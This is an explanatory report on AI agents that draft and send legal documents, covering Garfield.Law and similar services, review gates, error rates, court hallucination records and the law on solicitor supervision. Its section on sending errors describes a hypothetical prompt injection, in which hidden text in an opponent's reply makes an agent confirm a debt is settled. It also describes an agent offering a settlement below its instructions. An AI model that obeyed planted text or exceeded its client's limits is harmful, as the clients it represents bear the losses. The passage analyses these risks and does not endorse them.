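# Human review and recall for AI agents that draft and send legal documents

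## What does it mean for an AI agent to send legal documents without supervision?

A sending agent is an AI system that drafts a legal document and can itself email it, file it with a court, serve it on an opponent or submit it for signature. Most legal AI only produces a draft, which a lawyer then sends. When the software can also send the document, a mistake can reach a client, an opponent or a judge before anybody in the firm has read it. The sending action is the step that delivers the document to someone outside the firm, and an agent sends without supervision when no person looks at the document before that step.

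Definitions of "agent" vary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines an agent as software that contains one or more AI models, operates within an environment and takes actions in it. An agent acts through what engineers call "tools", such as a mailbox, a connection to a court's filing portal, or an e-signature service that sends a contract to its signatories. A drafting assistant returns text and waits for the next request, whereas an agent told to recover a debt plans the steps, calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next step. Joanna Goodman, writing in the legal press in early 2025, distinguished agentic systems by their ability to carry out a sequence of tasks without a separate prompt for each.

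Feng and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. Agency is the capacity to act, which depends on the system's tools, and autonomy is the extent to which its designers let it operate without its user. An agent with a browser, a mailbox and a filing account can stop to ask before every step, while one with only a calculator can run unattended all day. A buyer who knows that a product can file a court claim still doesn't know whether it will file one unasked, because developers decide that separately. The framework sorts agents by the user's role, from operator, the most hands-on, through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. For legal documents, most of the argument is about the difference between approver and observer.

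### From invoice to default judgment

Suppose a plumber in England has an unpaid invoice for £2,000. Garfield.Law, a law firm that provides its services through AI, handles debts like this, and its founder, the solicitor Philip Young, describes the process on the firm's podcast, *Litigating AI*. The plumber uploads the invoice and the written contract, if there is one. The system checks that this is a valid small debt claim and that the limitation period (the time allowed for suing, usually six years) has not run out, and it works out what interest the plumber can add. According to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*, it also checks Companies House, the public register of companies, to see whether the debtor is solvent. At this point, the system has not sent anything to the debtor or anyone else outside the firm.

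| Document | What it is | Sending action |
|---|---|---|
| Invoice | The plumber's overdue bill | None: the agent only reads it |
| Payment reminder | A polite request to pay | Agent emails or posts it to the customer |
| Letter before action | A formal warning that the plumber will sue unless the customer pays | Agent emails or posts it to the customer |
| Claim form, with particulars of claim | The form that opens the court case, with a statement of the facts and the sum owed | Agent files both with the court electronically |
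| Request for default judgment | An application for judgment because the customer has not answered the claim | Agent files it with the court |

The default judgment itself comes from the court. It orders the customer to pay, without a trial, because no defence arrived.

That is the short route, with four sending actions. The customer may pay at any point, which ends the matter, or admit the debt and ask for time to pay. If the customer defends the claim, there is compulsory telephone mediation and, if that fails, a hearing before a district judge. A defended claim requires much more paperwork. For the first claim that Garfield took to trial and won, a dispute over a few thousand pounds, Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm* lists nine documents: a letter before claim, particulars, a response to a counterclaim, a directions questionnaire (a form about how the court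 should manage the case), four witness statements and a trial bundle (the file of documents that the judge reads).

The software does not have to send every document itself. Garfield's users can download a letter and post it themselves, and the system then acts as a drafting assistant for that step and as an agent for the next.

### Where the person stands

In the plain sense, an AI agent sends a legal document without supervision when no person approves it first. Under the tightest arrangement, a person approves every document before it is sent. Under a looser one, a person reviews only some documents, chosen by type, by estimated risk or at random, and the agent sends the rest unsupervised. Under the loosest, the agent sends everything unsupervised and a person checks afterwards, perhaps by reading a log or only when a complaint comes in.

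A review gate is a point in the workflow where the agent must stop until a person approves, edits or rejects the document. A fixed gate applies to every document of a given kind, while a scored gate applies only to those whose estimated risk passes a threshold. A hold window is a delay between the decision to send and delivery, during which someone can still stop the document. Rollback means restoring the state that existed before an action, which is easy with a draft and usually impossible with a letter that the other side has read. A compensating action, such as a correction letter, reduces the effects of an irreversible action.

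It also matters who approves the document, because a client, a junior lawyer and a partner can catch different problems.

### Garfield.Law

The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates law firms in England and Wales, authorised its first purely AI-based firm, Garfield.Law, in May 2025 after an eight-month process. In its announcement, the SRA said the system "is not autonomous" and takes a step only where the client has approved it. Garfield also cannot propose case law (earlier judgments that support an argument), because language models are prone to inventing cases. Named solicitors are responsible for all the system's outputs. In August 2026, the SRA told every firm much the same about responsibility for AI-assisted work, according to Mondaq's *SRA AI Warning Notice*.

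Young and his co-founder Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, explained the design in *Garfield Law*, an American Arbitration Association podcast episode from August 2025. A set of fixed rules, which they call an expert system, controls what the language models may do. Ordinary code checks whether a claim exceeds the £10,000 limit or has run out of time, so neither question is left to a model. Several models work in parallel on different parts of the claim. The system then shows the user how it has interpreted the claim, such as which company number on an invoice it identified as the user's, and the user corrects or approves it. Long said the team spends most of its time on testing, including runs in which Garfield simulates both sides of a conversation with a customer who has a small debt or none. This is the founders' own account, though the SRA examined the firm's processes before approving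 it, and Young spoke of quarterly check-ins since.

Young has also checked documents himself, in addition to the client's approval. In May 2025 he told the Law Gazette that he was personally checking all outputs, which would clearly become unworkable if use of the system grew rapidly. At the launch, he told Legal Futures that he planned to watch every document until he was confident and then move to a "risk-based sampling approach", presumably reading a share of the documents picked according to risk. In August 2025 the podcast hosts still introduced him as the solicitor who reviews all the platform's outputs. *A Spotter's Guide to the AI Law Firm* (Wooff, July 2026) describes him as the "oversight layer", reviewing AI-generated content and handling escalations, but doesn't specify whether he reads all of it. There is no public sign that sampling has begun, though no firm evidence rules it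 out.

The user's approval of each step and the solicitor's check of the outputs are separate safeguards that cover different mistakes. The plumber knows whether he did the work and whether the money arrived, but he is unlikely to notice a badly pleaded claim. Young divides the labour this way too, with the client supplying the facts and the system supplying the knowledge of procedure. It therefore matters a good deal whether a letter waits for Young or goes out as soon as the client clicks. Wooff says the document leaves once the user is comfortable with it and the user deals with no human lawyer, which suggests that it doesn't wait. If that is right, only a layperson approves the document before it is sent, and the lawyer's check may come afterwards. A move to sampling would then reduce the lawyer's checking but leave the client's approval unchanged.

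Garfield said in mid-2026 that users had started more than 600 claims, ranging from about £30 to £10,000, and that it had recovered or resolved more than £500,000 in just over a year. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, repeats these figures and attributes them to Garfield's public statements. "Recovered or resolved" could include claims that ended without anybody being paid. Six hundred claims in thirteen months is fewer than fifty a month, and most of them probably ended after a letter or two. One solicitor could still read all of that, so Young would not yet have had to start sampling because of volume alone.

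The trial win has better support, although the judgment is unreported. Computer Weekly's *Artificial intelligence-based law firm wins in court* reports a three-hour hearing at Wandsworth County Court on 14 May 2026, with barristers on both sides. The claimant, a freelance consultant named Tamires Camal Taquidir, paid Garfield about £400. Most reports put the debt at £7,000, but an interview with her in *你的钱，可以讨回来了* (2026), from the Chinese news magazine 中国新闻周刊, gives £5,000 in unpaid fees plus court fees of £455 and £345. Owens (2026), in *A British AI law firm just won a court case*, wrote that Garfield prepared every trial document "without any human lawyer involvement". That is hard to reconcile with a founder who reviews the output, unless "involvement" means drafting. Young also found the candidates for barrister by ringing a set of chambers he knew.

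The most interesting change since the launch is in how documents enter the system. Xero's *Garfield* (2026), a listing in the accounting company's app store since July 2026, describes a connection that automatically reads users' overdue invoices and lets them select many at once. Garfield then "drafts and sends" the correspondence while the user is "kept informed at every stage". Read literally, this wording suggests that the user only observes. But it is advertising copy that doesn't mention approval, so it doesn't show that clients no longer have to approve documents. Still, bulk selection makes it less certain that clients review each step, since a finance team that selects two hundred invoices may not open all two hundred letters. Philip Young has said on the firm's podcast that some customers now put every debt onto Garfield once it is overdue by a set period. He also described with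 pride a user who recovered about £7,000 after four minutes in total on the platform, including the time spent uploading, reading and approving.

### Other services in late 2026

In contract negotiation, the sending action is delivering a marked-up draft to the other side. At Norm Law, a firm attached to the software company Norm AI, the client's in-house lawyers email an AI agent, which does the assignment first. Norm Law's chairman, Mike Schmidtberger, told Wooff that a senior associate then improves or at least reviews the work and sends it either to the other side or back to the client. A partner is responsible for the deal. As Schmidtberger describes the process, the agent never sends work outside the firm itself.

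When Goodman wrote about Simmons & Simmons, the international law firm was introducing an agent for non-disclosure agreements. A colleague emails the agent to ask for an agreement on the standard template, or forwards another party's draft for comments. In an example from Peter Lee, a partner at the firm, the agent returns the draft to the person who asked for it. So when Lee spoke of "removing the need for human interaction", the interaction removed was in the drafting.

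Mixus, an American vendor, also works by email and promotes its human approval step as a selling point. In Stanford CodeX's *Email-Based AI Agents for Law Firms* (2026), a recorded presentation, its chief executive Elliot Katz showed an agent that takes an investor's term sheet and returns a redline (a copy with proposed changes marked) and a list of issues. A customer can split a task into steps and name the person who must verify each one. According to the company, the software will not continue until that person approves, but sign-off is compulsory only if the customer has switched it on. Katz said some client firms require at least one partner to sign off before anything goes to a client. An audience member asked twice how Mixus prevents rubber-stamping, and Katz answered that the system records who approved, which puts the reviewer's reputation at stake.

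The newest English entrant, Conclusive Legal, is more conservative than Garfield. Legal Futures' *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval* (2026) reported its launch on 24 November. The firm takes disputes worth between £10,000 and £100,000, and its founder, Jessica Fitzgerald, says in Entrepreneur United Kingdom's *The £12bn SME justice gap* that a solicitor reviews every document before it reaches the court or the other side. Garfield leaves that check to the client. Judging by its label, Lawfairy, a "technology-only" law firm, is at the other extreme. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reported that it had completed its first consumer case, a UK visa for a Swiss national. It is unclear from the label who, if anyone, read the application before it was submitted.

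### How much unsupervised sending can anyone confirm?

These services provide no evidence that an AI agent sends legal documents without supervision. The best-documented fact is the SRA's May 2025 statement that Garfield acts only with the client's approval. Norm Law, Mixus and Conclusive Legal all describe a person between the draft and the recipient, though they have commercial reasons to say so, since law firms and their insurers want to hear it. Phrases that suggest otherwise, such as "drafts and sends" or "removing the need for human interaction", come from people selling or promoting the technology and don't make clear whether a person is involved before a document is sent.

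This is weak evidence that unsupervised sending is rare. Regulated firms announce their safeguards, and journalists write about regulated firms. A company that connects a general-purpose agent to its mailbox to chase its own customers needs no authorisation from the SRA and has no particular reason to tell anyone whether a person reads the letters first.

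## What errors do these agents make when nobody checks their work?

An agent that sends legal documents unsupervised can write a bad document, or it can send a good one to the wrong person, at the wrong time, or twice. A solicitor who carefully reads a letter before action will probably notice a wrong sum, but she can't tell from the letter that the email address belongs to a different customer. Most of the evidence is about bad documents, because researchers use benchmarks to grade documents and judges read them.

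### Errors in the document

Invented cases are the best-known error. A language model writes by predicting likely text, and legal citations follow a rigid pattern, so a model can easily produce a convincing citation to a judgment that no court ever gave. This is usually called a hallucination. The standard example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury claim against an airline. Damien Charlotin's public database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the court and the airline questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the judgments, which ChatGPT had also made up. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. An agent that handles its own correspondence could invent a case and then send the court a made-up copy of the judgment, without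 a lawyer being involved.

People can now pick up an invented case without choosing to use AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?*, a blog post (guestposter, 2026), quotes a Guardian report about Ravinder Dhillon, a senior crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer in an internet search. An agent that searches the web before it drafts could make the same mistake, and its records would show the invented case as a source it had found.

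A document can also cite a real case for something the case doesn't decide. Software that only looks up citations will miss this error because the case exists. In *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, Hicks (2026), who writes for Free Law Project, an American non-profit that publishes court records, recommends reading the cited case carefully. A document may also rely on a case that a later court has overturned. To catch this, she recommends a citator, a database that tracks what later courts did with each decision. Magesh (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, describes a hallucinated answer in which a LexisNexis research tool applied the abortion-law standard from *Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022.

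Wrong facts and sums are more mundane errors. Suppose the plumber's invoice gives a due date of 03/04/2026 and the model reads it in the American order, as 4 March instead of 3 April. The agent then claims 30 days too much interest, which is about £13 on £2,000 at 8% a year. Ordinary code can do the multiplication reliably, but it won't detect that the model misread the date. Few customers would fight over £13, but if a finance team hands over two hundred invoices in the same format, the agent may misread every date that works in both orders and make dozens of wrong claims.

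Omissions are harder to spot, since every sentence on the page may be correct. For example, the plumber has two unpaid invoices from the same customer, but the agent claims for only one. Hicks describes Harvey's research on AI-written court briefs, in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or left out strong arguments made in earlier filings. Software has no reference to check for such errors, and Hicks thinks only a lawyer who knows the client and the case is likely to catch them.

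Clauses in a contract refer to each other, so an agent can introduce errors by changing one clause without checking the rest. For example, clause 1 might define "Completion Date", and the agent might add a clause 12 that uses "Closing Date", which the contract never defines. Or the agent might insert a new clause 7, which moves every later clause down by one, so that the words "subject to clause 9" now point to the clause about serving notices instead of the cap on liability. These errors are easy to miss because each clause still reads well on its own, and the wrong reference may be twenty pages from the edit.

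Finally, a model that rewrites a whole document to make one change can also alter text that nobody asked it to change. For example, it might turn a 30-day payment term into a 60-day one. A lawyer who checks only the requested change will miss the error.

### How often the documents are wrong

Older hallucination figures are now of limited use. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Magesh's 2025 article for rates of 17% to 33% in legal research systems that look up sources before they answer. The products have changed since, and newer tests measure more than whether an answer contains false statements, so the old and new numbers can't be read as a trend.

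OpenAI tested Astra for Law, a version of its GPT-6 Astra model with a legal search index, on 200 US legal research questions from Vals AI's Legal Research Bench. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's Astra for Law*, 54% of the answers passed the overall correctness check in September 2026, compared with 38.7% when GPT-6 Astra had only web search. OpenAI's later announcement, *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence*, reports a rise from about 46% to 53.8% on the same benchmark in less than two months. The two reports shouldn't be combined into a trend, because the later one's starting score doesn't match September's 54%, presumably because the runs used different sets of questions. Even at the higher score in each report, nearly half of this leading system's answers failed the check.

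Longer assignments are closer to the work of an agent that drafts and sends legal documents. Harvey, which sells AI to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark (LAB) in May 2026. The agent receives the files for a client matter, finds the relevant ones and produces a finished memo, redline or court filing. Practising lawyers wrote the criteria for each task, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports results for several leading models on tasks that Harvey had kept private. *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a separate version with 120 private tasks from 24 practice areas, and OpenAI's later announcement gives the newest scores on that version.

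Figures for contracts are scarcer. Harvey has trained a model on top of Kimi K3 and reports that it completes 20% more of LAB's contract tasks than plain Kimi K3, a gain of 2 percentage points. These figures imply a pass rate of about 12%, up from about 10%, although rounding makes both estimates very rough. Harvey describes this as the best result so far on the contract tasks. Nobody seems to have published a 2025 or 2026 error rate for contract drafting alone.

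| Task | Sample | System | Failed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US legal research | 200 questions | Astra for Law | 46% | Business Standard |
| US legal research | The same 200 questions | GPT-6 Astra with web search only | 61.3% | Business Standard |
| Long legal tasks, May 2026 | Harvey's private set | Claude Opus 4.7 | 92.9% | Grupen and colleagues |
| Long legal tasks, May 2026 | Harvey's private set | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.6% | Grupen and colleagues |
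| Long legal tasks, May 2026 | Harvey's private set | GPT-5.5 | 97.9% | Grupen and colleagues |
| Long legal tasks, late 2026 | 120 tasks | Updated Astra for Law | 79.2% | OpenAI |
| Long legal tasks, late 2026 | 120 tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra | 85.0% | OpenAI |
| Long legal tasks, late 2026 | 120 tasks | Muse Wonder Full | 86.9% | OpenAI |
| Contract tasks | Contract part of LAB | Harvey's own model | About 88%, inferred | Harvey |

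Mercor's *Harvey LAB* reports a top score of 27.4% on LAB's 1,749 public tasks, meaning even the best agent failed almost three in four. The private sets are probably the better guide, because developers can practise on public tasks.

The all-pass score fails a task for a single missed criterion, whether the miss would lose a case, embarrass a firm or only annoy a partner, so these failure rates aren't rates of harmful error. Long tasks have many criteria, which makes at least one miss likely. For example, if a task has 50 criteria and an agent meets each of them 95% of the time, independently, it passes the whole task with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%, which is close to the best score in May. The figure of 50 is only an illustration, and in practice the misses probably cluster in the harder tasks.

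On the 120-task version, an answer also fails if it contains a hallucination, meaning a material claim that the source documents don't support. OpenAI reports that Artificial Analysis counted an average of 0.03 hallucinations per assignment for Astra for Law and 0.59 for Claude Opus 5.5, or about four and 71 across all 120 assignments. Astra for Law failed about 95 assignments, so at least ninety of those failures must have come from something else, such as a missed fact, an incomplete analysis or a required point left out. If that carries over to real work, the newest systems have nearly stopped hallucinating, which is the error software detects most easily, but they still make errors that take a lawyer to find. The figures come from OpenAI, which sells the winning system, though Artificial Analysis did the scoring.

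An agent with no human reviewer can still review its own work. Grupen and colleagues found that agents that checked a draft and then revised it scored 1.5 points higher on average, while those that drafted without any later check scored 1.2 points lower. The difference is large given that the top score is 7.1%, but it is a correlation, and agents that revise may be better agents anyway. Even with self-review, agents failed to meet at least one criterion in more than nine tasks in ten.

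None of these tasks resembles writing a payment reminder for a £2,000 invoice. A system that fills in a short letter from fixed wording should do far better than one that drafts an acquisition strategy, so it would be wrong to apply the 79% failure rate to Garfield. But no independent test of such letters seems to be public, so it would be equally wrong to assume that Garfield's rate is near zero.

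### What repeated editing does to a document

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how much 19 models damaged the text of documents they edited. It used real documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting ledgers and computer code, but did not focus on legal ones. The researchers gave each model an edit and then its reverse, such as splitting a ledger into separate files by type of expense and then merging them. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so the researchers could measure the damage without paying an expert to mark each answer. Each test had ten of these round trips, or twenty edits.

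After twenty edits, the three best models (Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4) had lost an average of 25% of the content, and the average across all 19 models was 50%. About 80% of the total loss came from sudden collapses, in which a document that had stayed almost intact through several round trips lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one. With GPT-5.4, 13.9% of documents had suffered a collapse after two edits and 55.2% after twenty. A firm that tests an agent on one round of changes and likes the result has therefore learned rather little about how the agent will perform in the fifth round of a negotiation.

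Weaker models mostly deleted material, while the best ones mostly kept it but introduced errors. Those errors are harder to catch when skimming, because a missing clause leaves a gap in the numbering but a changed notice period looks like any other. Models also did worse on longer documents. After twenty edits, GPT-5.4 scored 91.4 out of 100 on documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) and 59.9 on documents of about 10,000 tokens, the length of an ordinary commercial contract.

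Editing tools let an agent replace a single phrase and leave the rest alone, but in this experiment they made the four models tested worse, by an average of 6 points. Laban and colleagues used a basic agent set-up and say that a more sophisticated one might do better. Their edits, such as splitting and merging a whole document, were also harder than most legal edits, such as changing a payment term. The models are improving quickly, too. OpenAI's scores on the test rose from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, with 16 months between the versions, and newer models have appeared since. Even with these caveats, the experiment shows that damage can appear late, in one large step and outside the passage that the lawyer asked about.

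### Errors in the sending

A bad draft does no harm until it is sent. Sending can also introduce errors, such as a wrong address, that make even a perfect letter harmful. The table gives an invented example of each sending error, mostly from the plumber's claim.

| Error | Example |
|---|---|
| Wrong recipient | The plumber has two customers called J. Patel, and the agent emails one customer's letter before action to the other |
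| Wrong matter | The letter reaches the right customer but demands payment of somebody else's invoice |
| Wrong version | The plumber corrects the sum in the draft, and the agent files the uncorrected copy |
| Offer beyond instructions | The plumber will settle for £1,800, and the agent offers to take £1,500 |
| Missed filing | The agent waits for an answer to a question while the limitation period runs out |
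| Premature filing | The letter gives the customer until Friday to pay, and the agent files the claim on Thursday |
| Duplicate after a retry | The court's portal accepts the claim, the connection drops before the confirmation arrives, and the agent files again |
| Hidden instruction | The customer's reply contains white text on a white background, telling the agent to confirm that the debt is settled, and the agent does so |

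An agent can file the same claim twice because a lost confirmation and a failed submission look the same to the software. Retrying is harmless when the agent is only reading a web page, but retrying a filing can leave the customer with a second court fee and a second case to answer. A person might call the court before trying again, but an agent needs an instruction for this situation, so the developer has to have anticipated it.

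Engineers call the hidden instruction "prompt injection". A language model receives both its user's instructions and the incoming document as text, and it has no fully reliable way to tell which words it should obey and which it should only read. With most office software the danger comes from strangers, but in litigation the other side routinely sends documents and benefits if the agent makes a mistake. The same email could tell the agent to withdraw a claim, reveal the lowest offer that the plumber would accept or forward the file. An assistant that only drafts can make the same mistake, but somebody still has to send the bad reply.

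An offer that exceeds the agent's instructions belongs here, even though the mistake is in the wording, because the customer can accept the offer once he has the letter. Before the letter is sent, the £1,500 is only a poor suggestion.

The best documented case of the wrong version being issued involves a court's own staff. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, a challenge to Mississippi's restrictions on teaching about diversity. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool, and the district court issued a temporary order that cited a non-existent appeal decision, named the wrong parties, quoted invented passages of legislation and relied on declarations from people who didn't exist. The court later said that the draft should never have been entered on the court record and called the errors "clerical". The Fifth Circuit, the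 federal appeal court for the region, disagreed, and in October 2026 it vacated the preliminary injunction and sent the case to a different judge.

That order contained several document errors, which mattered because of a sending error. As far as the account goes, no agent filed the order, but an agent with access to a folder of drafts could make the same mistake, particularly when the file names differ by one digit.

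The editing experiment offers some indirect evidence about errors involving the wrong matter. Laban and colleagues normally gave the models extra documents on a related topic that the task didn't need. Removing them improved scores by 2% to 8% after twenty edits. A law firm's files are full of similar documents, such as last year's lease of the same building or another claim against the same debtor. The experiment suggests that giving a model irrelevant files makes mistakes more likely, though it didn't test whether a model sends anything to the wrong person.

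Confidential information can also reach the wrong recipient before the agent sends the document. The SRA's *Misuse of AI* (2026), a warning notice dated 17 August, reports cases of people entering confidential client information into public AI tools. It cites the Upper Tribunal, which hears immigration appeals and had compared putting client letters into ChatGPT with placing them on the internet. The SRA warned that the client may permanently lose legal professional privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential. Those cases involved people using chatbots, but an agent may pass the same file to several outside services while it drafts one letter, so the number of possible leaks depends on the tools it uses as well as the people it can send documents to.

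No rate seems to be available for any of these sending errors by legal agents. The fair comparison is with people, who also often send emails to the wrong address. UK organisations must report the more serious personal data breaches to the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, and these reports include misdirected emails. But a count of reports doesn't show how many emails people sent correctly, and it leaves out mistakes that nobody noticed or thought serious enough to report. A firm that wants to know whether its agent is worse than its staff would have to measure both on the same kind of mail.

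### What the court records count

Charlotin's database is the largest public record of document errors. It covers decisions in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone relied on material that AI made up, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The latest exact count comes from Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, which checked the site on 12 October 2026. The database, last updated on 10 October, then held 2,184 cases, of which 1,492 were American. In May it held 1,455 cases in total.

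Many of these 2,184 cases involve people who represented themselves. In the American entries, Vaquill counted 885 such people and 587 cases with a lawyer. Only 116 of the 587 ended in a recorded professional sanction, since judges often just issue a warning. The American cases with a lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 by mid-October. Worldwide, Hicks put the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800 in November.

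The British numbers are smaller. The SRA received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026, and the Law Gazette lists inaccurate citations, supervision and confidentiality among the issues under investigation. These reports are not findings of misconduct. Pinsent Masons reported itself over misleading letters to a court, according to Global Legal Post's *SRA issues AI hallucination warning after 42 reports of potential misuse*. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), listed 100 confirmed or suspected UK cases by 28 October 2026. The two counts measure different things, because most people who represent themselves have no regulator they could be reported to.

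Very different lawyers have submitted documents containing AI errors. Engadget's *The AI industry wants models to assist in legal battles* describes a bankruptcy motion from Sullivan & Cromwell, one of the highest-earning firms in the United States, that contained 42 AI fabrications. The firm, which presumably had enough staff to check a motion, wrote an emergency letter to the court in April 2026. The same article covers Shahryar Mazaheri, an Ontario lawyer who used Grok to draft a written argument for a client's appeal. The argument contained false citations as well as legal principles that Grok had invented, and a tribunal ordered him to pay $31,150 in costs. Looking up the citations would have exposed the false cases but not necessarily the false principles.

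Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* summarises LawDistrict's analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented citations made up 53%, misdescribed cases 26% and false quotations 20%. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) also ranks invented citations as the most common error in incidents up to December 2025. Both sources cover only errors that people caught, and models probably make a different mix. An opponent can prove in a minute that a cited case doesn't exist, but nobody can look up an argument that the brief left out, and no judge will write about it if the client never learns that a better argument existed. In LAB, by contrast, most of the newest system's failures were unrelated to hallucination.

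Even the trend is unclear. Legal Reader reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, more than the 526 in all of 2025, but Law360's *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* reports that the worldwide number fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the number peaked early in the year. Models might have improved or lawyers might have become more careful, but judges might also have stopped writing about such cases, or recent cases might not have been recorded yet. In Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, Charlotin said that maintaining the database was "really starting to feel a bit too much".

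### Can these records predict what an unsupervised agent would do?

The recorded cases can't supply an error rate, because nobody knows how many documents people have filed with AI's help. The number of recorded cases is roughly the product of four things: the number of AI-assisted filings, the share that contain a serious error, the chance that somebody notices the error, and the chance that a court writes about it and the decision reaches the database. Only the product is known. Suppose, for illustration, that American lawyers have filed a million AI-assisted documents. If half of the filings with serious errors ended up in the database, the 587 recorded cases would mean about 1,200 such filings, or 0.12% of the total. If one in a hundred did, there would be 58,700, or nearly 6%.

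The chance that somebody notices an error also depends on the document. A court brief goes to a judge and usually to an opponent who has good reason to look for fake cases. A payment reminder goes to a customer who may have no lawyer and may pay without questioning it. If the plumber's claim ends in default judgment, nobody on the other side has contested the sum. Businesses are most likely to hand agents these high-volume, low-value documents, and errors in them are among the least likely to reach a database of judgments.

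Most of the recorded cases involved people representing themselves, who may not have known how to check a citation. The rest mostly involved lawyers, who should have known how. In both groups, a person normally decided to file the document. When that person filed it unread, the court received what an unsupervised agent would have sent. To that extent, the records are good evidence that models produce serious errors in real cases and that these errors reach judges when nobody reads the draft properly.

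But the records leave out every error that a person caught, and an agent with no reviewer would have sent those too. If reviewers find and correct 70% of harmful errors, the model made about 3.3 errors for each one they missed. The error rate without review is the rate after review divided by one minus the detection rate. A firm that sees errors in 1% of its reviewed documents should expect about 3.3% if it removes the reviewer and changes nothing else. The 70% is an assumption, and reviewers often miss more than they expect to.

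The records also don't cover sending errors. In the typical case, a person chose the recipient, attached the document and decided when to file it. Charlotin collects only decisions about invented content, so a case in which an agent sent a flawless claim to the wrong defendant, or sent it twice, wouldn't qualify.

The records also don't show what kind of software was involved. Of the 587 American lawyer cases, Vaquill found a named tool in only 117. ChatGPT was the most common, and roughly 30 to 40 entries named a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't be used to compare tools, because nobody knows how many lawyers use each one, and they don't separate chatbots from agents, whose errors could be very different. Garfield can't propose case law, so its design should rule out the invented citations that make up more than half of LawDistrict's list. The plumber's claim could still contain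 a misread date, a forgotten invoice or the wrong J. Patel, and the court records offer almost no evidence about such errors.

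## When must a lawyer review a document before it goes out?

English and American law seldom require a lawyer to read a particular document before it goes out. Usually they make someone responsible for the document and let that person decide how closely to check it. For a few documents, however, the law requires a person's signature, honest belief or own words, which software can't supply. Those documents always need human review before they are sent, even if their estimated risk is close to zero.

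### Doing the work and answering for it

The Legal Services Act 2007 reserves six kinds of legal work in England and Wales for authorised people. One is the conduct of litigation, which covers issuing a claim, prosecuting or defending it, and taking formal steps such as serving documents. Anyone who does this work without authorisation or an exemption commits a crime and faces up to two years in prison. People who sue in their own name are exempt.

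The leading decision on delegating such work is the Court of Appeal's *CILEX and others v Mazur and others* (2026), which began as *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys*. Charles Russell Speechlys, a law firm, wanted more than £50,000 in fees from two former clients, Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart, and hired a second firm to recover the money. That firm's head of commercial litigation, Peter Middleton, drafted the claim form, filed it through the courts' online system and signed the particulars of claim. Mazur and Stuart, who represented themselves, discovered that he had no practising certificate. The High Court held in 2025 that an unqualified employee could support a solicitor in conducting litigation but couldn't conduct it, even under the solicitor's supervision. On that reading, debt-recovery firms across the country had routinely been committing offences.

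The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. Sir Colin Birss, who gave the main judgment, split the Act's key phrase, "carry on the conduct of litigation", in two. The "conduct of litigation" means the tasks, such as issuing a claim, and to "carry on" that conduct means to direct, control and be responsible for those tasks. A clerk who files a claim on a solicitor's behalf therefore performs the task, but the solicitor carries on the conduct of litigation.

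The profession's history supported this reading. In *Waterlow*, a House of Lords case of 1883, law stationers had collected probate documents for solicitors, and the judges found nothing unlawful in this because a solicitor was responsible for every application. In *Myers v Elman* (1940), a solicitor argued that he shouldn't pay costs because his managing clerk had run the case, but the House of Lords made him pay. Solicitors had long delegated work while remaining responsible for it, and Birss concluded that Parliament hadn't meant to change this in 2007.

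The solicitor must put proper supervision in place as a condition of this permission, and Birss left the details to the regulators. Some work needs approval before each step. For routine work, he said, regular meetings and checks on a sample of the employee's output may be enough. Middleton's supervisor had talked to him regularly about individual cases and met him monthly to discuss his work. Birss found it hard to see why the litigation had gone on so long after the supervisor described this arrangement.

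The argument about prior approval matters most for agents. The Law Society, which represents solicitors, first argued that a solicitor had to approve every claim before an unqualified employee issued it, even if the limitation period was about to expire and nobody could reach the solicitor. The SRA didn't go that far. It accepted that staff could issue simple debt claims under rigorous controls, with flow charts showing what to do and when to ask for help, even though the solicitor might not know that a particular claim existed. The Law Society adopted this exception. CILEX, the legal executives' professional body, replied that the exception undermined the argument for prior approval, because if a solicitor can be responsible for a claim she has never seen, her responsibility can't depend on approving it. The court agreed that the Act doesn't require the prior approval that the Law Society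 and the SRA had argued for.

The judgment in *Mazur v Charles Russell Speechlys* says a solicitor may check only a sample of the work in "routine" circumstances. A court would probably call a claim for an undisputed £2,000 invoice routine, but the judgment doesn't say that every debt claim is. Solicitors Journal's article of the same name presents standard debt claims as the court's example of work that can be sampled, but that example comes from the SRA's argument.

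The decision is now settled law because nobody appealed further, as Coupland (2026) confirmed on behalf of CILEX in *Mazur*. The SRA expanded its guidance from nine pages to 24 to take account of the judgment, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*.

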